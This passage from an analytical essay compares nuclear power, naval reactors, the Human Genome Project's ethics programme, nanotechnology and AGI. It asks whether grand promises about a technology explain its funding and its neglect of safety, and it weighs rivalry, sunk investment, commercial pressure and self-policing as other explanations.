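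The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in a 2025 paper, which reported three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every group, people were more concerned about present harms than about extinction.

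The experiments are good evidence that the two worries do not compete in ordinary readers' minds, but they do not show what happens when time or money is limited. A legislative committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on face recognition, and a foundation can't give the same dollar to both.

The companies' grades don't suggest that concern about future risks has displaced work on current harms. In the Future of Life Institute's index, no company did better on existential safety than on current harms, and seven of the nine did worse. The reviewers used different indicators for each, so the grades aren't strictly comparable, but a company that focused on extinction at the expense of its present users should have done better on existential safety.

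American governments also dealt with both in October 2026. Hashim and Irwin report that a federal group called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biological security and loss of control in the same week that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over alleged harm to children. Different officials did the two jobs under different laws. The critics' concern is more realistic where the same people have to do both, as in a small regulator with only a few AI experts.

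## Was the idea the cause, or did rivalry, money and institutions matter more?

Grand promises, heavy spending and weak safety work have often gone together, but something else, such as rivalry, could have caused all three. A government that fears a rival may spend heavily on a technology and rush its testing, and its scientists may then make grand promises to defend the budget. In that case, the spending and the safety work would be much the same without the promises.

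A made-up example shows how misleading the pattern can be. Suppose 50 of 100 research programmes are racing a rival state. Forty of those 50 make grand promises, but only 10 of the other 50 do. Governments ignore the promises and give heavy funding to 80% of the racing programmes and 20% of the rest. Then 34 of the 50 programmes with grand promises get heavy funding, compared with 16 of the 50 with modest ones, so grand promises seem to double the chance of heavy funding even though they have no effect.

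Comparing only programmes that faced the same rivalry would remove this error, but it would hide part of a promise's effect if the promise had helped to start the rivalry. States race for things they believe are valuable. American officials, for example, feared Soviet cybernetics in 1962 partly because they believed what its supporters said about it.

Besides rivalry between states or companies, three explanations are common. People who have built laboratories and hired staff want to keep using them, even after the original reason has gone. Companies face commercial pressure because they lose sales while they wait for safety tests. An organization that both promotes and regulates a technology, as the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did, may judge it too favorably. All of these could operate in a country where nobody had made grand promises about a technology.

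### What gets the most money

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) compare the budgets of several huge projects. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme each took about 0.4% of American national income, which would have been roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, cost the equivalent of about $400 million a year. Levin and Maas attribute the gap to strategic stakes. They overstate the gap somewhat, because they scaled the Manhattan and Apollo budgets to the size of the economy but adjusted the genome project's budget only for inflation.

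Apollo helps separate the effect of rivalry from that of the idea, because the United States was racing the Soviet Union to the Moon but did not expect a landing to solve problems such as hunger or disease. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is nearly the reverse. Supporters of fusion promise almost unlimited energy, much as supporters of the breeder reactor did, but the several countries that share ITER's cost are not racing each other to finish it. Levin and Maas put that cost at just under $2 billion a year during construction. Apollo, with a rival but a more modest promise, attracted far more money, though part of the difference may be that a Moon landing costs more than a single experimental reactor.

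Rivalry does not guarantee funding. From 1983 to 1993, the Pentagon's research agency spent only about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued roughly what people now call AGI. Levin and Maas think the agency misjudged how close the technology was. More money might not have helped much, because nobody yet knew how to break the problem into parts that engineers could solve.

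In 2020 Levin and Maas also thought that private companies could not afford an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The $740 billion that four companies planned to invest in 2026 is about nine times their figure of $80 billion. Much of that money pays for data centres that serve existing customers, so the total doesn't measure belief in AGI. But it shows that companies competing for sales can spend on a scale that Levin and Maas expected only from states.

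### The genome project's ethics money

Supporters of the human genome project called the genome the "holy grail" of biology and expected it to transform the treatment of disease. Yet the project was the first large American science programme to reserve part of its budget for studying the harm it might do, so grand promises do not always make people neglect the dangers.

James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, announced this at a press conference in October 1988, when he became the project's first director at the National Institutes of Health. The share for ethics began at 3% and rose to 5% in 1991, and Congress made 5% a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other agency in the project, had no such plan until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials in 1989. Watson warned the department that "Congress will chop your head off" if it didn't pay for ethics,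 according to Hanna (1995) in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*.

The pressure to fund ethics research came largely from concerns other than the promise itself. American states had once sterilized people to improve heredity, and members of Congress worried that insurers and employers would discriminate against people with bad genes. Some observers called the ethics money an "unavoidable political tax" that Watson accepted to get his science funded. Lori Andrews, a law professor who later led the programme's working group, reported that he said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". But people who had worked closely with him told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the ethics research.

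The money supported more than 480 projects and totalled nearly $317 million, according to Benowitz's *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The ELSI Experiment* (2014). The National Human Genome Research Institute, which now runs the programme, put the 5% share at $23.5 million for the 2023 fiscal year in its summary *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

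*Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) credits the research with contributing to a 2008 law against genetic discrimination. Its findings also informed a government report that became part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics, a company that held patents on human genes. These are real achievements, but many other people campaigned for the same results, and the law came 18 years after the first grants. In 2014 the programme's director, Jean McEwen, made the more modest claim that it had most affected how scientists conduct genomics research. For example, it improved the consent forms that volunteers sign and the rules for sharing their data.

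The researchers had money but little power. The director whose project they examined could dismiss members of the working group at will. In 1996 Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed their plan for a book on genetics and behaviour, and Andrews resigned in protest. The sociologist Troy Duster, who replaced her temporarily, wanted the group to be independent. He thought the division of money between science and the study of its social consequences was absurd, and asked, "What about 50:50?" By 1997 the group no longer existed. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins meant to curb it, and note that other federal committees took over some of its work on policy.

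A legal minimum evidently protects a budget better than a company's promise does. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team failed within a year, whereas the genome project's required 5% for ethics research lasted through a race with a private company, Celera, that began in 1998, and outlasted the project. But the ethics share was also easy to tolerate, because sequencing carried no risk of a meltdown and legal research on insurance did not delay it. A failed cooling test, by contrast, could delay dozens of reactors.

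### Nanotechnology's two per cent

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build almost anything cheaply by placing molecules one at a time. He expected them to bring great abundance and cure disease, but warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control and destroy life on Earth. Drexler was the technology's most famous promoter and one of the first people to warn about it. Several founders of AI companies later took on both roles for AI.

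Most of the money went to other things. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began in 2001, pays for research on materials and devices between about 1 and 100 billionths of a metre in size, such as drug carriers, computer chips and anti-fog coatings for space helmets. Its funding totals nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026. The more immediate danger from such materials is that workers might inhale them or that they might build up in the environment.

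The initiative's budget includes a "responsible development" category, which covers health and safety research and some work on ethical and legal questions. The 2023 figures below come from *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2025 Budget* (National Science and Technology Council, 2024), and the others come from the council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026).

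| Fiscal year | Whole initiative | Responsible development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2,162 million | $52.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2024 | $2,248 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The Department of Energy, one of the largest funders, reported $470 million of nanotechnology research in 2024 and nothing for responsible development. It may have left that work to agencies such as the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers. But the 2026 budget request would have cut that institute's nanotechnology funding from $8 million to zero.

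The request would have cut the whole nanotechnology initiative by about a third and its funding for responsible development by about two thirds. The timing does not fit the theory that grand promises crowd out safety work. In 2004, officials spoke of nanotechnology feeding the hungry and letting the blind see. By 2026, when they proposed the cut, they were mainly presenting it as a way to keep American leadership in fields like computer chips and AI. A simpler explanation is that the same administration was trying to cut most kinds of federal science.

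### The Navy's reactors

The US Navy's nuclear programme is the closest comparison to civilian nuclear power. It used the same water-cooled technology and the same two main manufacturers, and it also moved quickly. Admiral Hyman Rickover's office opened in August 1948, and the submarine Nautilus went to sea less than seven years later. If haste and fear of the Soviet Union were enough to make people neglect safety, these reactors should have been dangerous.

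By the end of 2024, American naval reactors had run for more than 7,600 reactor-years, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025). Brandon Williams (2026) writes in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that no American vessel has had a reactor accident or radioactive release that harmed people or the environment. The 3/*n* rule used for the AEC's accident records gives an upper limit on the rate of such accidents of about one per 2,500 reactor-years, at 95% confidence.

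The record is good, with some qualifications. Williams runs the agency that shares responsibility for the programme, and his standard is fairly lenient, since the accident at Three Mile Island had no detectable effect on public health either. The record also covers only reactors, so it excludes the loss of two nuclear submarines, Thresher and Scorpion, which sank in the 1960s with everyone aboard. Naval reactors are smaller than the commercial reactors of the late 1960s, so they have less decay heat to remove after a failure.

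Rickover's engineers began with the design, choosing small, fairly simple reactors that remain stable after a sudden change without immediate action by the operator. The Idaho National Laboratory contrasts his approach with the AEC's, which relied on remote sites and engineered safeguards to limit the consequences of an accident. Distance could not protect submarine crews, who sleep close to the reactor.

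Training was the next defence. Future operators now spend 24 weeks learning theory and another 24 training at a working reactor, where they must qualify before joining a ship. They must qualify again on board. Rickover wanted them to know how to follow a procedure and to understand why it worked. That kind of understanding could have helped the operators who misread their instruments at Three Mile Island.

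He also made individuals answer for their work. He interviewed every officer who applied, sometimes in a chair with shortened front legs, so that the candidate kept sliding forward while trying to think. When someone asked about his obsession with safety, he said he had a son and wanted everything he built to be safe enough for his son to operate.

NASA (2003) studied the programme for lessons about human space flight, though the loss of the space shuttle Columbia interrupted the work. Its team found that important decisions needed the agreement of the programme manager and every technical manager concerned. If nobody disagreed, managers had to arrange for someone to criticize the proposal. The Navy's engineers also studied disasters at other organizations, and in May 2003 the NASA team attended their training session on the loss of the shuttle Challenger.

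The NASA study is some evidence against the view that one organization should never both build and police a technology. Naval Reactors, as the programme is also known, did both, and NASA's team thought safety was so much a part of every job there that it didn't need a separate safety office. However, a Naval Reactors official helped verify the team's description. The team also suggested that NASA strengthen its own independent safety groups, so it evidently did not think every organization could police itself.

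The Navy had advantages over the AEC. It operated the reactors itself, so its sailors would be the first to suffer from a bad one. It didn't have to persuade investors or sell electricity more cheaply than a coal plant. Rickover stayed in charge for more than 33 years, long enough to live with the results of his early decisions, whereas a company could sell a reactor and move on to the next customer.

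But military control does not produce safety by itself. The Soviet Navy was in the same race and had a much worse record. In 1961, a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight men who improvised a new cooling system died of radiation within weeks.

Rickover never claimed that his reactors would solve most human problems. When he retired, he called nuclear ships "a necessary evil" and said he would like to sink them all. His programme shows that people can work quickly under military pressure without neglecting safety, but not whether someone who expected unlimited benefits would have been as careful. Alvin Weinberg is better evidence on that point because he did expect such benefits and still pressed for safer reactors.

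### Comparing the cases

| Case | Promise | Money | Risk accepted | Safety effort | Rivalry | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computer-run economy | Very broad | Little for the network itself | Little physical danger | No sign of any | Cold War abroad, ministries at home | Communist Party and ministries |
| American civilian nuclear power | Very broad | 73% of federal energy research, 1948–1977 (all nuclear research) | High: the AEC licensed plants before key tests | Fell in the late 1960s as orders grew | Strong in the 1950s, weaker later | The AEC, also the promoter, until 1975 |
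| American naval reactors | Narrow | Steady military funding | Low by design, though crews live beside the reactor | Part of every job | Strong | The programme itself |
| Human Genome Project | Broad within medicine | About $400 million a year | Discrimination and loss of privacy | 3%, later 5%, for ethics and law | Weak, then one private competitor | The centre that paid for it, with pressure from Congress |
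| Nanotechnology | Very broad at first | Nearly $47 billion since 2001 | Uncertain effects on health | 2.4% in 2024 | Moderate | Funding agencies and separate regulators |
| AGI | Broadest of all | Up to $740 billion in 2026 from four companies, not all for AGI | Some developers estimate a 10% or higher chance of disaster | About 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week | Very strong | Mostly the companies, with some state laws |

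The safety percentages are not comparable because they measure grants to lawyers and ethicists in one row, mainly health research in another, and computer time in a third. The Navy's programme has no percentage because its engineers did not separate safety from the rest of their work.

Rivalry explains funding better than any other factor in the table. It fits naval reactors, the early civilian programme and AI, but not the Soviet network, which ministers refused to fund in the middle of the Cold War, or the genome project, which Congress supported without a military race. Rivalry explains safety much less well, because the American and Soviet navies were rivals but treated their reactors very differently. It may do the most harm when competitors are closely matched. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, describes a model of such races in which safety research can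 increase the danger by encouraging competitors to use immature systems sooner.

Past investment helps explain why programmes continue. Congress kept paying for the Clinch River breeder for six years after President Carter tried to end it. But past investment cannot explain why a programme began, and people sometimes abandon expensive work. Rickover gave up sodium cooling even after sending a sodium-cooled submarine to sea.

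Commercial pressure could explain why manufacturers resisted reactor safety research, and it is consistent with Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. But two of those manufacturers, Westinghouse and General Electric, also wanted to profit from their Navy work, and there they met stricter standards because the Navy insisted on them and could pay for them. The Atomic Energy Commission didn't need a commercial motive to spread fallout from its crater-digging nuclear explosions.

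The conflict between promoting a technology and policing it fits the AEC very well and the genome project's working group fairly well, but it does not fit Rickover's programme. The most important difference seems to be who would suffer from an accident and who had the power to stop the work. The Navy would have suffered the loss itself, and it could halt a ship or reject a design. The AEC's regulators had doubts about emergency cooling but no research budget, and the public would have borne most of the harm.

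This explanation also fits AI poorly. Company leaders would die along with everyone else if a superintelligence killed humanity, so they have as much personal reason to be careful as any submarine captain. But a captain can remove the danger from a reactor by shutting it down, while a company that stops developing AI may leave the danger almost unchanged because its competitors can continue.

Each of these explanations still leaves a role for the promise. The AEC chose which safety research to cut partly because of its hopes for breeder reactors. AI companies would have less reason to race if nobody expected AI to transform the economy. Across these cases, though, the breadth of a promise doesn't predict how much money a technology received or how carefully people handled it.

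### How far six cases can be trusted

Six cases are too few to separate the explanations properly. If a programme can have or lack each of five features (a grand promise, rivalry, sunk investment, commercial pressure and a promoter that polices itself), there are 32 possible combinations, and six programmes can cover at most six of them.

The six cases are not a random sample, either. People still quote Lewis Strauss on electricity too cheap to meter because he was wrong. Someone who predicted in 1900 that electricity would transform factories, farms and homes was right, and few people now study that prediction as an example of hype. The American naval programme has the opposite bias, because people study it for its success. Grand promises that never attracted any money are also missing, since they left few budgets and committee records behind. Including them would probably make promises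 look less powerful.

The AEC made the liquid-metal breeder its top priority in 1965 but did not publish its analysis of the benefits until 1969, when it already had a programme to defend. A promise made after a decision cannot have caused it, though it may help sustain funding. For many of the spending decisions in the table, the surviving statements come from people who were asking for money and had an incentive to make the benefits sound large.

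Comparisons between nuclear technology and AI have further weaknesses. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of these comparisons say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is harder to detect, private companies do much of the work, experts disagree more about the danger, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably. Some of these objections apply less to comparisons with nuclear power stations, because private companies also built those and experts also disagreed about their dangers.

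Hatz argues that comparing two different technologies can still be useful, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would not work for AI. Rickover's methods are an example. His naval reactor programme developed 27 designs in the 55 years to 2003, about one every two years, and its engineers could use what they learned from one design in the next. Sailors could practise on a working reactor before they went to sea. AI companies, by contrast, release new models several times a year, and nobody can practise controlling a superintelligence before someone has built one.
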